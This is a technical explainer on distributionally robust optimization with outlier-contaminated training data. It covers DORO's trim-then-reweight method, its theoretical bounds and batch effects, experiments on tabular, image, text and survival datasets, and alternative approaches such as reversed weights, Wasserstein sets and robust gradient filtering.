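Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels seldom dominate the selection for long because their losses vary erratically from one epoch to the next, while the losses of rare groups stay high. That may be part of the reason, but the ceiling of ε/α is a simpler explanation. With α at 0.5 and 20% of labels wrong, the bad labels can take at most 40% of the weight, and less in the networks with a higher α. At α = 0.2, they could take all of it. This score also measures how well the networks recognize unfamiliar images, not how often they classify familiar ones correctly.

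### Hedging against shift and resisting contamination

Robust statistics, an older field, also deals with data that differ from the distribution of interest. It assumes that some of the data are corrupt and looks for an estimate that fits the clean distribution behind them, whereas DRO assumes that the data are sound and looks for a model that will still perform well if the distribution changes later.

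*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) considers the worst case over total variation distance, which lets an adversary replace a fraction of the data with anything. With an unbounded loss, this worst case is infinite for every model. The paper adds that the worst distribution typically pushes outlying points further out, which increases their influence and works against the aim of resisting corruption. The f-divergences considered here do not let the adversary move points, so it can increase the influence of outliers only by giving them more weight.

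The adversary could still choose the clean distribution. With 100 examples, this distribution puts weight 0 on the five mislabeled examples and about 1.05 on each of the other 95. Its chi-square divergence from the training data is 0.05, well inside a radius of 0.5, so the worst-case loss is a valid upper bound on the clean loss. But the clean loss is 0.17 and the bound is 0.99. The mislabeled examples account for most of the difference, so lowering the bound largely means training on the wrong labels.

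Zhu and colleagues show that an extra assumption can reconcile the two aims. They restrict the worst case to distributions with a stability property, such as a mean that changes little when any small fraction of the points is deleted. With that restriction, the worst case resists outliers, and with unlimited data no estimator has a better worst-case guarantee. An f-divergence ball has no such condition. In the example, deleting the five mislabeled points more than halves the average loss, from 0.365 to 0.17.

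Work that combines DRO with robustness to contaminated data is fairly recent. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) observes that DRO research mostly addresses uncertainty about the distribution and leaves contaminated data to robust statistics. Its uncertainty set contains the distributions that could have produced the observed data through a known noise process, so handling wrong labels would require knowing how often each class is mislabeled. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) calls DRO's sensitivity to outliers a practical obstacle and studies whether DRO can still be solved efficiently when a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt.

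*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reverses the adversary by picking the weights in the ball around the training data that minimize the average loss, on the view that high-loss examples are more likely to be mislabeled. With KL at temperature 1, this reversal would cut the mislabeled examples' share of the weight from 5% to 0.1%. It would also cut the rare group's share from 5% to 1.4%, because that group's losses are high too.

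## Trimming the highest losses before taking the worst case

DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their COMPAS experiments, discards the fraction ε of the data with the highest losses and lets the adversary reweight the rest. The user has to guess ε as well as α or the radius. The method also depends on the bad examples having higher losses than all the others, including those from the rare group it is meant to protect.

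### A best case, then a worst case

DORO starts from Peter Huber's contamination model, a standard tool of robust statistics. It describes the training distribution as a mixture:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

P is the clean distribution, and P̃ can be any distribution, such as one with wrong labels or corrupted images. The learner is given only samples from the mixture P_train, with no indication of which came from P̃. The aim is a low worst-case loss over distributions near P, not near P_train.

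P is unknown, but it has to be one of the distributions that remain after someone removes a share ε of P_train. The DORO risk is the smallest worst-case loss among all these candidates:

DORO risk of θ = minimum over P′ of the worst-case loss of θ around P′

Here P′ can be any distribution that satisfies P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′ for some distribution P̃′. The minimization can delete any example or multiply its weight by at most 1/(1 − ε). The adversary then reweights the result under the usual limits.

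Theorem 5 of the paper shows that deleting the share ε of examples with the highest losses solves the inner minimization. No other way of removing a share ε leaves fewer examples above any given loss level. The worst-case loss cannot go up when the losses go down, so this choice is best at every radius. The theorem assumes continuous distributions, so that the cut can fall exactly at ε, and it covers the family of divergences that includes chi-square and CVaR.

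The DORO risk is a minimum over candidate distributions that include the clean distribution P, so it is never higher than the worst-case loss around P. Because it can underestimate that loss, the usual argument that the CVaR bounds every group's loss no longer applies to it.

### The batch algorithm

Training works on batches of n examples, and each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the losses of the batch and sort them.
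2. Drop the εn highest losses, with εn rounded down to a whole number.
3. Find the threshold η that minimizes F(θ, η) over the remaining examples.
4. Hold η fixed and take a gradient step on θ to reduce F.

The function F saves the algorithm from searching over weights, because its minimum over η equals the worst-case loss. With averages taken over the remaining examples, it is

- for CVaR, η + (1/α) × the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)
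- for chi-square, η + √(1 + δ) × the square root of the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²

For CVaR, the best η is the loss at the cutoff of the worst fraction α. For chi-square, a quick one-dimensional search finds it.

The earlier set of 100 examples has 90 easy ones, five from a rare group and five with wrong labels. Trimming the 5% of examples with the highest losses removes exactly the five mislabeled ones. CVaR at α = 0.1 then covers the worst 9.5 of the remaining 95 examples, which are the five rare ones and 4.5 easy ones, so the rare group gets 5/9.5 of the weight, or about 53%. The threshold η is 0.1, and the trimmed CVaR is 0.1 + 10 × (5 × 1.4)/95, or about 0.84, compared with 2.75 without trimming.

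The rare group's weight rises only slightly, since it already had 50%. But the remaining weight is distributed differently, so the rare group's share of the influence on the model's scores, measured by weight times the slope of the logistic loss, rises from 44% to about 90%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ε.

| Fraction trimmed | 5 mislabeled | 5 rare | 90 easy |
|---|---|---|---|
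| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3% | 21% | 52% | 28% |
| 5% | 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 8% | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Trimming too little leaves some wrong labels with a lot of weight, but trimming too much removes the rare group. At ε = 10%, the trimmed CVaR is 0.1, which would look excellent even though the rare group's loss is still 1.5.

### What rounding does in small batches

The algorithm rounds εn down, so it trims nothing when εn is below 1. Zhai and colleagues used batches of 128 examples for COMPAS and for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, and batches of 400 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. At ε = 0.005, the algorithm trims two examples from a batch of 400 but none from a batch of 128, because 0.64 rounds down to 0. When it trims nothing, the method is identical to plain DRO. At a batch size of 128, this happens for any ε below 1/128, or about 0.8%.

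Above that point, rounding down makes the fraction actually trimmed smaller than ε. In a batch of 128, trimming removes one example (0.8%) at ε = 0.01 and 25 examples (19.5%) at ε = 0.2.

At these batch sizes, random variation in the number of outliers matters more than rounding. Suppose 1% of the data are outliers and they always have the highest losses. About 28% of batches of 128 contain no outliers, so the algorithm discards a good example, probably a hard one. About 37% contain two or more, so at least one survives. With α = 0.1, the adversary spreads its weight over 12.7 examples, and a single surviving outlier gets about 8% of that weight. Larger batches reduce both problems.

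### Guarantees for the clean distribution

Theorem 6 bounds the worst-case loss of the model that minimizes the DORO risk on the contaminated distribution. Suppose the loss is never negative and, under the clean distribution P, the average of the loss raised to some even power m is bounded for every θ. Then, with no assumptions about the outliers, this model's worst-case loss around P exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times ε^(1/b − 1/m), where b is 1 for CVaR and 2 for chi-square.

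| What is bounded | CVaR | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| average of ℓ² | ε^(1/2) | no rate |
| average of ℓ⁴ | ε^(3/4) | ε^(1/4) |
| the loss itself | ε | ε^(1/2) |

The last row follows from the limits on how much weight a share ε of the data can receive. The limit is ε/α for CVaR and roughly √(δε) for chi-square, so if ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, the CVaR limit falls a hundredfold and the chi-square limit only about tenfold. The rates in the upper rows are worse because the few good examples that trimming removes by mistake may have very large losses.

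The theorem applies to infinite data and the exact minimizer, which gradient descent may not find because trimming makes the objective non-convex, even for a linear model with a convex loss. Suppose ten examples have the same input, six with label +1 and four with label −1, and ε is 0.4. The best solution discards the four negative examples and predicts +1 with ever greater confidence, which drives the loss toward zero. But if the model's score starts slightly below zero, the positive examples have the highest losses, so trimming discards four of them. Training on the remaining two positive and four negative examples moves the score to ln(2/4), or −0.69, a local minimum where the model is wrong on six of the ten examples.

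*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* gives an efficient algorithm with an error guarantee. It uses a Wasserstein ball as the uncertainty set and applies to models whose loss is a convex function of a linear score, with bounded slope. The algorithm also handles a stronger kind of corruption, in which someone inspects the sample and then replaces a share ε of it. With about d/ε examples for d features, up to logarithmic factors, its error is proportional to √ε, the same rate as DORO's for CVaR with bounded second moments.

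That paper also proposes two sanity checks for any method of this kind. With no shift between training and use, the method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning, and with no outliers it should reduce to ordinary DRO. CVaR-DORO passes both, since at α = 1 the adversary cannot reweight examples and the method minimizes the trimmed average loss, while at ε = 0 it is CVaR. The paper still warns that combining f-divergence sets with outlier awareness could be counterproductive, because these sets emphasize extreme points. This objection applies to DORO when trimming misses outliers. With ε at 3% in the 100 examples, the two remaining wrong labels still had a fifth of the weight.

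### How loose the bound on the worst group is

Theorem 7 is the one that matters for groups. Let α be the share of the smallest group in the clean data, and suppose the average of ℓ² under P is at most σ² for every model. The average loss of the worst group on clean data is then at most the larger of two numbers:

- 3 × the DORO risk for CVaR at level α
- (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

The chi-square version at the matching radius has a DORO risk at least as large, so it gives a bound too.

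With α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the second number is 30 × 0.1005, or about 3.0, so the theorem's bound on the loss can't be lower than that however well training goes. A model that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that is just guessing. At the same α and σ, the second number would fall to 0.1 only if about one example in 90,000 were contaminated.

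Part of this looseness comes from the proof. The clean distribution and the trimmed one differ in at most a share ε/(1 − ε) of their probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that share of the clean data contributes at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) to the average loss, and CVaR multiplies the contribution by at most 1/α. So the worst group's loss is at most

DORO risk + (σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

In the example, this is the DORO risk plus 1.0. The sum is never more than two-thirds of the bound in Theorem 7.

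The extra term in the bound can be exact. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the clean data, and about a tenth of that group has a loss of 9.95. All other losses are zero, so σ is 1. If the outliers also have zero loss, trimming 1% of the training data removes exactly those high-loss examples. The DORO risk is then zero, even though the group's average loss is 1.0. A better proof could not close this gap, because the high-loss examples cannot be told apart from outliers using the losses alone.

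### The zero-one result survives trimming

Trimming changes which surrogate losses the adversary can weight, but it does not escape the theorem that the worst-case error ranks classifiers by average error. Consider a classifier that is wrong on a share p of the data. Trimming removes its mistakes first. The remaining error rate is max(0, p − ε)/(1 − ε), and the CVaR of what remains is

min(1, max(0, p − ε)/(α(1 − ε)))

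This depends only on p and never decreases as p rises. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Error rate | CVaR, no trimming | CVaR, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 91% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

Trimming slightly raises the error rate at which saturation occurs, from α to ε + α(1 − ε), which is 10.9% here. It also creates ties at low error rates, because every classifier with an error rate of at most ε now scores zero. At ε = 0.2, a perfect classifier would tie with one that is wrong on a fifth of the data.

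The same holds for any f-divergence. The adversary faces a classifier with the reduced error rate, which never falls when p rises, so the earlier theorem applies. If it were possible to train directly on the zero-one loss, DORO would therefore have no advantage over ERM, so any improvement has to come through the surrogate loss.

### Experiments on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared ERM, two kinds of DRO and their trimmed versions. They used a two-layer network on COMPAS, a ResNet-18 image network on CelebA, and the language model BERT on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. They ran each method with ten random seeds on COMPAS and CelebA and five on CivilComments. For each method, they chose the settings and training epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

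The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in percent. The margins are 95% confidence intervals for the mean over seeds.

| Method | COMPAS: average | Worst | CelebA: average | Worst | CivilComments: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 95.0 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 92.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 82.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 89.1 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 90.5 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
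| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 83.9 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 90.1 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 82.2 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 90.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons with plain DRO, though by very different amounts. On COMPAS, DORO outperformed ERM by 0.3 or 0.4 points. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO gained 3.4 points over ERM, but the confidence intervals overlap.

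The gains are largest on CelebA, but they do not fit the paper's explanation for DRO's poor results very well, because plain DRO already helped the worst group there despite outliers. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 53.9% to 66.4%, and chi-square DRO raised it to 67.8%. Trimming added another 5.7 points for CVaR, about a third of CVaR-DORO's total gain over ERM, and 0.6 points for chi-square, which is well within the margin of error.

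On CelebA, trimming clearly improved CVaR's average accuracy. Plain CVaR had lowered average accuracy by 12 points, and CVaR-DORO recovered ten of them. With chi-square, trimming lowered average accuracy slightly further, from 83.9% to 82.2%.

### The best settings

The best ε on COMPAS was 0.2, with α = 0.5. This ε is close to the share of the training set that Zhai and colleagues deleted in their removal test, and as in that test, it is unclear whether the discarded records are bad or only hard to predict.

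On the two larger datasets, the best ε was 1% or less. CVaR-DORO did best on CelebA at α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005. With these settings, it drops two photographs from each batch of 400 and gives weight to the 80 or so with the highest losses among the rest. Plain CVaR at α = 0.2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%, below ERM, and the 66.4% reported for it came from a different α.

Two photographs seem too few to explain a difference of 22 points. Under plain CVaR, they would have had only 2/80 of the weight, and the slope of the logistic loss is at most 1, which limits each photograph's gradient with respect to the scores. They may do more damage over thousands of steps, because photographs that the network never fits would have some of the highest losses in every epoch. Alternatively, worst-group accuracy under CVaR may vary greatly with small changes in the settings or the chosen epoch.

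The paper's stability measurements make the second explanation plausible. For each CelebA run, Zhai and colleagues computed the standard deviation of test accuracy across all training epochs, in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square DRO | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

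Trimming made both average and worst-group accuracy more stable for both divergences. It removed most of the instability in average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy still varied far more under DORO than under ERM.

When worst-group accuracy swings by 20 points between epochs, a typical epoch is probably much worse than the one with the highest validation score. Choosing the best epoch requires group labels for the validation data, so the reported accuracies apply only to users who have those labels.

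Someone who also has group labels for the training data can do better, judging by the tests by Jo and colleagues, where group DRO reached 89.3% on the clean celebrity photographs. The setups differ, but a 17-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

### Later tests of the same idea

The closest thing to an independent test comes from *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), which studies models that predict how long patients will live. DORO does not apply directly to these models because their usual loss, the Cox model's, compares each patient who dies with everyone still alive at that time. Changing one patient's weight therefore changes other patients' terms in the loss, so patients do not have separate losses to sort and trim.

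The method keeps both stages but makes them adjustable. One set of weights, capped at 1/(1 − ε) times the original, describes the cleaned data. A second set, capped at 1/α times the first, represents the adversary. The algorithm raises the second set where that increases the loss, lowers the first set where the second set's cap binds most tightly, and then updates the model. When the loss is a plain sum over examples, the exact solution is to trim the share ε with the highest losses and reweight the worst fraction α of the remainder, which is CVaR-DORO.

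A simulation isolates the effect of trimming. Of the 3,000 training cases, 90% came from one group, 8% came from a second and 2% were outliers, with α fixed at 0.1. The score was the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model orders correctly, where 0.5 is chance. Without trimming (ε = 0), test scores swung widely during training, as they did for chi-square DRO. With 5% trimmed (ε = 0.05) and all other settings unchanged, scores were stable and the worst group reached about 0.70. The standard Cox model was also stable but reached only about 0.55. The trimmed share was two and a half times the true share of outliers, but this did no visible harm, even though the smaller group was only 8% of the data.

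Kim and colleagues also used two medical datasets: METABRIC, which covers breast cancer, and FLC, which covers a blood protein and survival in the general population. They deliberately corrupted the training data by giving the 2% of patients with the highest predicted risk survival times that implied low risk. The scores below are for linear models, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | METABRIC: overall | Worst group | FLC: overall | Worst group |
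|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model with a penalty | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.793 | 0.618 |
| Outlier-robust Cox model | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.626 |
| Trimming, then worst case | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.798 | 0.631 |

On METABRIC, trimming raised the worst group's score by 0.04 over chi-square DRO, and the gain was similar or larger with small neural networks. On FLC the gain was 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. The combined method also predicted survival times on FLC less accurately than the penalized Cox model, with an average squared error of 0.119 against 0.100.

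These results are closer to what a user could expect in practice than those on CelebA, since Kim and colleagues chose the settings without group labels. However, the corruption suits the method, because patients with a very high predicted risk and an artificially long survival have unusually high losses, while real recording errors may not. Chi-square DRO also had a slightly lower loss than the trimmed method on the hardest METABRIC test cases (5.825 against 5.835), although it ranked patients in the worst group less accurately.

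Zhai's 2025 thesis returns to DORO and repeats the CelebA result of 72.2%. It lists among its main conclusions that good performance under a change in distribution is extremely hard to achieve, and that heuristics such as reweighting usually don't work as expected.

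## Other ways to limit the weight of suspect examples

DORO deletes the examples with the highest losses, so the user has to guess how many to delete. Other methods keep every example but give high losses less weight, or they build corruption into the uncertainty set. The approach with the strongest guarantees leaves the losses unchanged and looks for examples that distort the gradient.

### Reversing the sign of the weights

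At a fixed temperature γ, KL DRO minimizes γ ln(average of exp(ℓ/γ)). Changing the sign of γ gives

−γ ln(average of exp(−ℓ/γ))

This reverses the adversary, as in the method for noisy labels described earlier, and makes each example's weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/γ). Attentional-biased stochastic gradient descent, a 2023 training method, uses a positive scaling factor for data with rare classes and a negative one for data with noisy labels.

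With the logistic loss and γ = 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability p that the model gives to an example's label, so training with the reversed objective maximizes the average of p. This is the same as minimizing the average of 1 − p, a loss that is at most 1 for any example, however wrong the prediction. Since 1 − p is also the chance of a mistake if the classifier draws its prediction at random from its own probabilities, reversing the adversary turns training into a smooth version of minimizing the average error rate.

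In the earlier set of 100 examples (90 easy, five from a rare group, five mislabeled), the mislabeled examples account for 28% of the total pull on the model's scores under ERM. Reversed weights at γ = 1 reduce that share to 1%, and also reduce the rare group's share from 22% to 10%.

The method fails when the model is confidently wrong about good examples. An example's pull is now proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest on the decision boundary and almost zero far from it. At margin −4 it is 0.018, compared with 0.98 under ERM. If a network has learned early that birds over land are landbirds, the waterbirds on land can do very little to correct it. The user also has to choose one sign for the whole dataset, and so must decide in advance whether high-loss examples are mostly rare cases or mostly mistakes.

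Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, included KL weighting in a training procedure that allows either sign. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on copies of the test photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The error was 25.1% with ERM, compared with 26.0% for KL weighting tuned on ordinary validation data and 24.4% for KL weighting tuned on damaged images of the same kind as the test images. They did not add wrong labels to the training set, so the experiment shows only that the weighting did little against this kind of shift.

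### Temperatures and sets for the labels

An adversary can also work inside a single example by choosing weights on the classes. Label-distributionally robust losses, which date from 2021, do this with a KL penalty. If there are K classes, sₖ is the score of class k and s_y is the score of the labeled class, the loss is

λ ln((1/K) Σₖ exp((sₖ − s_y)/λ))

At λ = 1, this loss equals cross-entropy minus the constant ln K. The class weights sum to 1, so the gradient of an example's loss with respect to any one score is at most 1 in absolute value. The temperature λ can vary by example, so it can be set higher where the label looks doubtful.

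With two classes, the pull of an example with margin m is 1/(1 + e^(m/λ)). A misclassified example has a negative m, so its pull is above one half at any temperature λ. Raising λ to 4 for the five mislabeled examples alone lowers their pull from 0.98 to 0.73, and their share of the total from 28% to 23%. Raising it to 4 for all 100 examples lowers the mislabeled examples' share to 9%, mostly because the pull of the easy examples nearly quadruples. The rare group's share also drops, to 7%.

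Label relaxation, another option in the procedure of Hanselle and colleagues, replaces each label with the set of all label distributions that give it a probability of at least 1 − α. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's prediction to the nearest distribution in the set, so a prediction inside the set has zero loss.

With α = 0.1, relaxation doubles the mislabeled examples' share of the total pull among the 100 examples, to 57%, even though it sounds lenient toward wrong labels. An example's pull becomes 0.9 − p, or zero if p is above 0.9. The easy examples have p = 0.905, so they no longer have any pull. The mislabeled examples have p = 0.018, so their pull only falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Relaxation stops the model from becoming overconfident about examples it has already fitted, but it does almost nothing about an example with a loss of 4.

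### One set of weights inside another

The survival models of Kim and colleagues, introduced with DORO, have one set of weights q′ for the cleaned data and another, q, for the adversary:

minimize over θ and q′ the maximum over q of L(q, θ)

L(q, θ) is the loss of the model θ when the patients have weights q. Both sets of weights are capped as described earlier. At α = 1, the second cap forces q to equal q′. If the loss is also a plain sum over examples, only the trimming remains.

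With the Cox loss there are no separate losses to sort, so Kim and colleagues use the derivative of the total loss with respect to each patient's weight instead:

1. Raise the adversary's weights q where the derivative is high, then restore the caps.
2. Take the patients whose weight lies strictly between zero and its cap, and average their derivatives.
3. For each patient at the cap, measure how far the derivative exceeds that average, and lower q′ by an exponential factor that grows with the excess.
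4. After several rounds of these updates, take a gradient step on θ.

For a plain sum, the derivative is the example's own loss. In the 100 examples with α = 0.12, the ten hard examples are at their caps, and the adversary spreads the rest of its weight over easy ones with loss 0.1. The excess over 0.1 is 3.9 for a mislabeled example and 1.4 for a rare one, so the update lowers the weights of both kinds, but those of the mislabeled examples much faster. If the losses stay fixed, repeated updates end at exact trimming. In training the losses change, and the rare group can lose weight that it should have kept.

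The method kept its advantage on METABRIC, the breast cancer data, when the model was a neural network instead of a linear one. Kim and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and corrupted the survival times as before, but for 5% of the training patients instead of 2%. The table shows the worst group's C-index, averaged over ten runs.

| Hidden units | Ordinary Cox network | Outlier-robust Cox network | Chi-square DRO | Coupled weights |
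|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| 4 | 0.474 | 0.506 | 0.519 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.482 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.582 |
| 16 | 0.467 | 0.477 | 0.494 | 0.568 |

The standard deviation between runs was about 0.04 to 0.06 for the coupled method, so its gain over chi-square DRO is clear at 8 and 16 units but less clear at 4.

The chi-square figures come from a version that splits the sample to get around the dependence between patients. A second version, which applied chi-square DRO to the full Cox loss, did far worse. With two hidden units it scored 0.395 on the worst group and 0.456 overall, so it ordered patients less accurately than chance. The added outliers are patients whose outcomes contradict their risk, and an adversary that concentrates on them could lead the model to reverse its ranking.

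On FLC, the blood protein data, the gain was about as small as with linear models. With two hidden units, the worst group scored 0.630, compared with 0.624 for chi-square DRO and 0.623 for the ordinary network. The overall score was 0.777, slightly below chi-square DRO (0.785) and the ordinary network (0.782).

Huang, Lei and Shi independently proposed a nested form of DRO in 2026. Kim and colleagues say it covers only losses that are plain sums.

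### Uncertainty sets that allow for corruption

The Wasserstein distance, a kind of transport distance, measures effort as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving 1% of the data by 10 units therefore takes 0.1 units of effort, the same as moving all the data by 0.1 units.

Under ordinary transport distances, a tiny share of extreme outliers puts two otherwise identical datasets far apart. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in 2023 to address this. To compute their distance, one can replace a share ε of one distribution without penalty before measuring the transport distance. The model then minimizes the worst-case loss over every distribution within a radius ρ of the training data by this measure. If at most a share ε of the training data is corrupt, this set contains the clean distribution and every distribution within transport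 distance ρ of it.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that this set suits a different problem, where the training data are sound and the outliers appear after deployment. Three of the paper's objections concern training on corrupt data.

The guarantee worsens with the number of features, and the worst case can be infinite. Suppose we estimate an average from corrupt data, with squared distance as the loss, and the adversary's budget limits the share of data moved times the distance moved. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move a share 0.1/R of the data by R units. This adds roughly 0.1/R × R² = 0.1R to the average loss. Since R has no limit, every estimate has the same infinite worst-case loss. The logistic loss of a linear model grows only in proportion to the distance, so the same move adds a limited amount however large R is.

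The third objection is the most telling. Suppose there is no shift at all, so that ρ = 0. A method for corrupt data should then reduce to something like trimming. The worst case of outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO instead becomes

(1 − ε) × (CVaR at level 1 − ε) + ε × the highest possible loss

The adversary deletes the fraction ε of the data with the lowest losses and moves that weight to the worst point it can find. In the 100 examples with ε = 0.05, it deletes five easy examples. If no point can have a loss above 4, the worst-case average loss is 0.36 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.56, compared with an average of 0.365 over all the examples and 0.17 over the clean ones.

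Nietert and co-authors also have a version that is easier to compute. It only deletes data, and it requires the average squared distance from a chosen center to stay below σ². As σ grows without limit and ρ goes to zero, its worst case becomes the CVaR at level 1 − ε, which is 0.379 in the example. This CVaR can raise an example's weight by a factor of at most 1/0.95, so the mislabeled examples go from 5% of the weight to 5.3%. In this limit the method doesn't resist the outliers, but it treats them about as ERM does, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 gives them half of the weight.

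The limit σ² could make this version resist outliers, because it rules out distributions that keep many points far from the center. Choosing the limit requires knowing roughly how spread out the clean data are. It also helps only against points with unusual features. A landbird labeled as a waterbird has the features of an ordinary landbird, so a bound on distance would hardly affect it.

In 2024, Wang, Shen, Zavlanos and Johansson took a related approach using unbalanced optimal transport, which allows probability mass to be added or removed, with a penalty, instead of requiring all of it to be moved. Removing a distant outlier can then incur a smaller penalty than moving it. Their objective also subtracts a penalty, based on prior knowledge, from points that are likely to be corrupt. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, the method did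 better than both ordinary and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO in experiments with corrupt training data, but it has no explicit bound on its estimation error. Its success depends on the prior knowledge being right, since that knowledge determines which points are penalized.

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) combines two kinds of set. A KL ball covers the error from having a finite sample, and a Lévy–Prokhorov ball covers corruption by letting a share ε of the data move anywhere and the rest move only within a small region. If that region shrinks to nothing, the corruption part gives the same formula as above, including the term for the highest possible loss. Bennouna and Van Parys acknowledge that methods in robust statistics differ from theirs, because those methods identify and suppress outliers by relying on assumptions about the clean distribution.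 Their approach makes no such assumptions, so it cannot rule out that a high-loss example is genuine, and it guards against there being more like it.

### An efficient algorithm with a guarantee

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* uses robust statistics to handle corrupt training data and, separately, a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution to handle later distribution shift.

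The shift is the easy part. Let w be the parameters of the linear model and ζ the steepest slope of its loss, and suppose that the adversary may move features but not labels. For the logistic and hinge losses, the worst case over a ball of radius ρ is exactly

average loss + ρζ × (length of w)

The adversary reaches this value by moving a tiny share of the data very far, as in the infinite case above. With these losses, the gain per unit of effort is at most the slope of the loss times the length of w. Robust training therefore becomes ERM with an ordinary penalty on large parameters, and it weights all examples equally. This avoids the preference for outliers, but waterbirds on land, a rare group, still make up only 1.2% of the objective.

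The corrupt data require more care. The gradient of the average loss is an average of vectors, one per example, each equal to the slope of the loss times the features. The algorithm replaces this average with a robust estimate of the mean:

1. Give every vector the same weight and compute the mean.
2. Find the direction in which the weighted vectors vary the most.
3. Measure each vector's squared distance from the mean along that direction.
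4. Lower the weights of the most distant ones, in proportion to that squared distance, with the farthest going to zero.
5. Repeat until the filter has removed about a share 2ε of the total weight, and return the mean.

A counterexample from the same paper shows why direction matters more than size. Suppose the clean data have 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and 5% of the data are outliers at the point where the first feature is 10 and the others are 0. The typical clean point is also about 10 units from the origin, so distance from the origin does not distinguish the outliers. The task is to estimate the mean of the clean data, using squared distance as the loss.

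DORO at α = 1 starts from the contaminated mean, whose first feature is 0.5. The outliers have a loss of about 90, while clean points average about 100 and the worst exceed 120, so trimming the 5% of points with the highest loss removes only clean ones. The outliers then make up 5.3% of the remaining points, and the estimate settles near 0.53. Repeating the step never removes an outlier, and the error grows with the square root of the number of features.

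The filter avoids this problem and removes all the outliers in its first pass. The variance along the first feature is 5.7, compared with about 1 along the others. In that direction, the outliers are at a squared distance of 90 from the mean, while clean points average about 1.2.

DORO's mistake in this example is damaging if the goal is to estimate the mean, but it raises the average loss on clean data only from 100 to about 100.3. In a classifier trained with a surrogate loss, the damage would depend on whether the corrupted direction matters for predictions.

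The filter does not have to find every outlier. The proof relies on stability, which means that removing any fraction ε of the clean vectors moves their mean by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Outliers that survive the filter must be similar enough to the clean vectors that they cannot move the mean much further than that.

This is the source of the √ε error rate given earlier. The theorem assumes that the variance of the clean features is at most σ² in every direction, and it assumes nothing about the labels. The worst-case loss of the trained model then exceeds the best achievable one by at most a constant times

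σζ√ε × (length of the best w)

The number of iterations is proportional to 1/√ε, so 1% corruption requires tens of steps, ignoring constant factors. The user has to supply ε, σ and an estimate of the distance from the starting point to the solution. A search that starts with an overestimate of this distance and repeatedly halves it can replace the estimate.

The bound weakens as the best w gets longer. With ε = 1%, σ = 1, ζ = 1 and a best w of length 5, the error term is 0.5 times a constant that the paper does not state. For comparison, a model that outputs zero everywhere has a logistic loss of 0.69. Confident classifiers have long parameter vectors, so the guarantee is weakest for the classifiers that fit best. For the hinge loss, the paper removes the dependence on length by also assuming that the data do not bunch up near any dividing plane. The error is then proportional to ε^(1/4),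 which is about 0.32 at 1% corruption.

The main text contains theorems and no experiments. It leaves other uncertainty sets and non-convex losses, and so neural networks, as open problems.

### One objective with many settings

Hanselle and colleagues describe a robust objective by three choices: the reference distribution, the set of distributions around it, and whether to take the worst or best case over that set. ERM uses the training data as the reference and a set with one member. Ordinary DRO takes the worst case over a ball, and the reversed KL weights take the best case.

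Their training procedure has successive stages for inputs, labels and example weights, and each stage can be pessimistic, optimistic or off. DORO does not quite fit, because it takes a best case and then a worst case over the same example weights, while the weighting stage allows only one setting. For the same reason, the coupled method of Kim and colleagues does not fit either.

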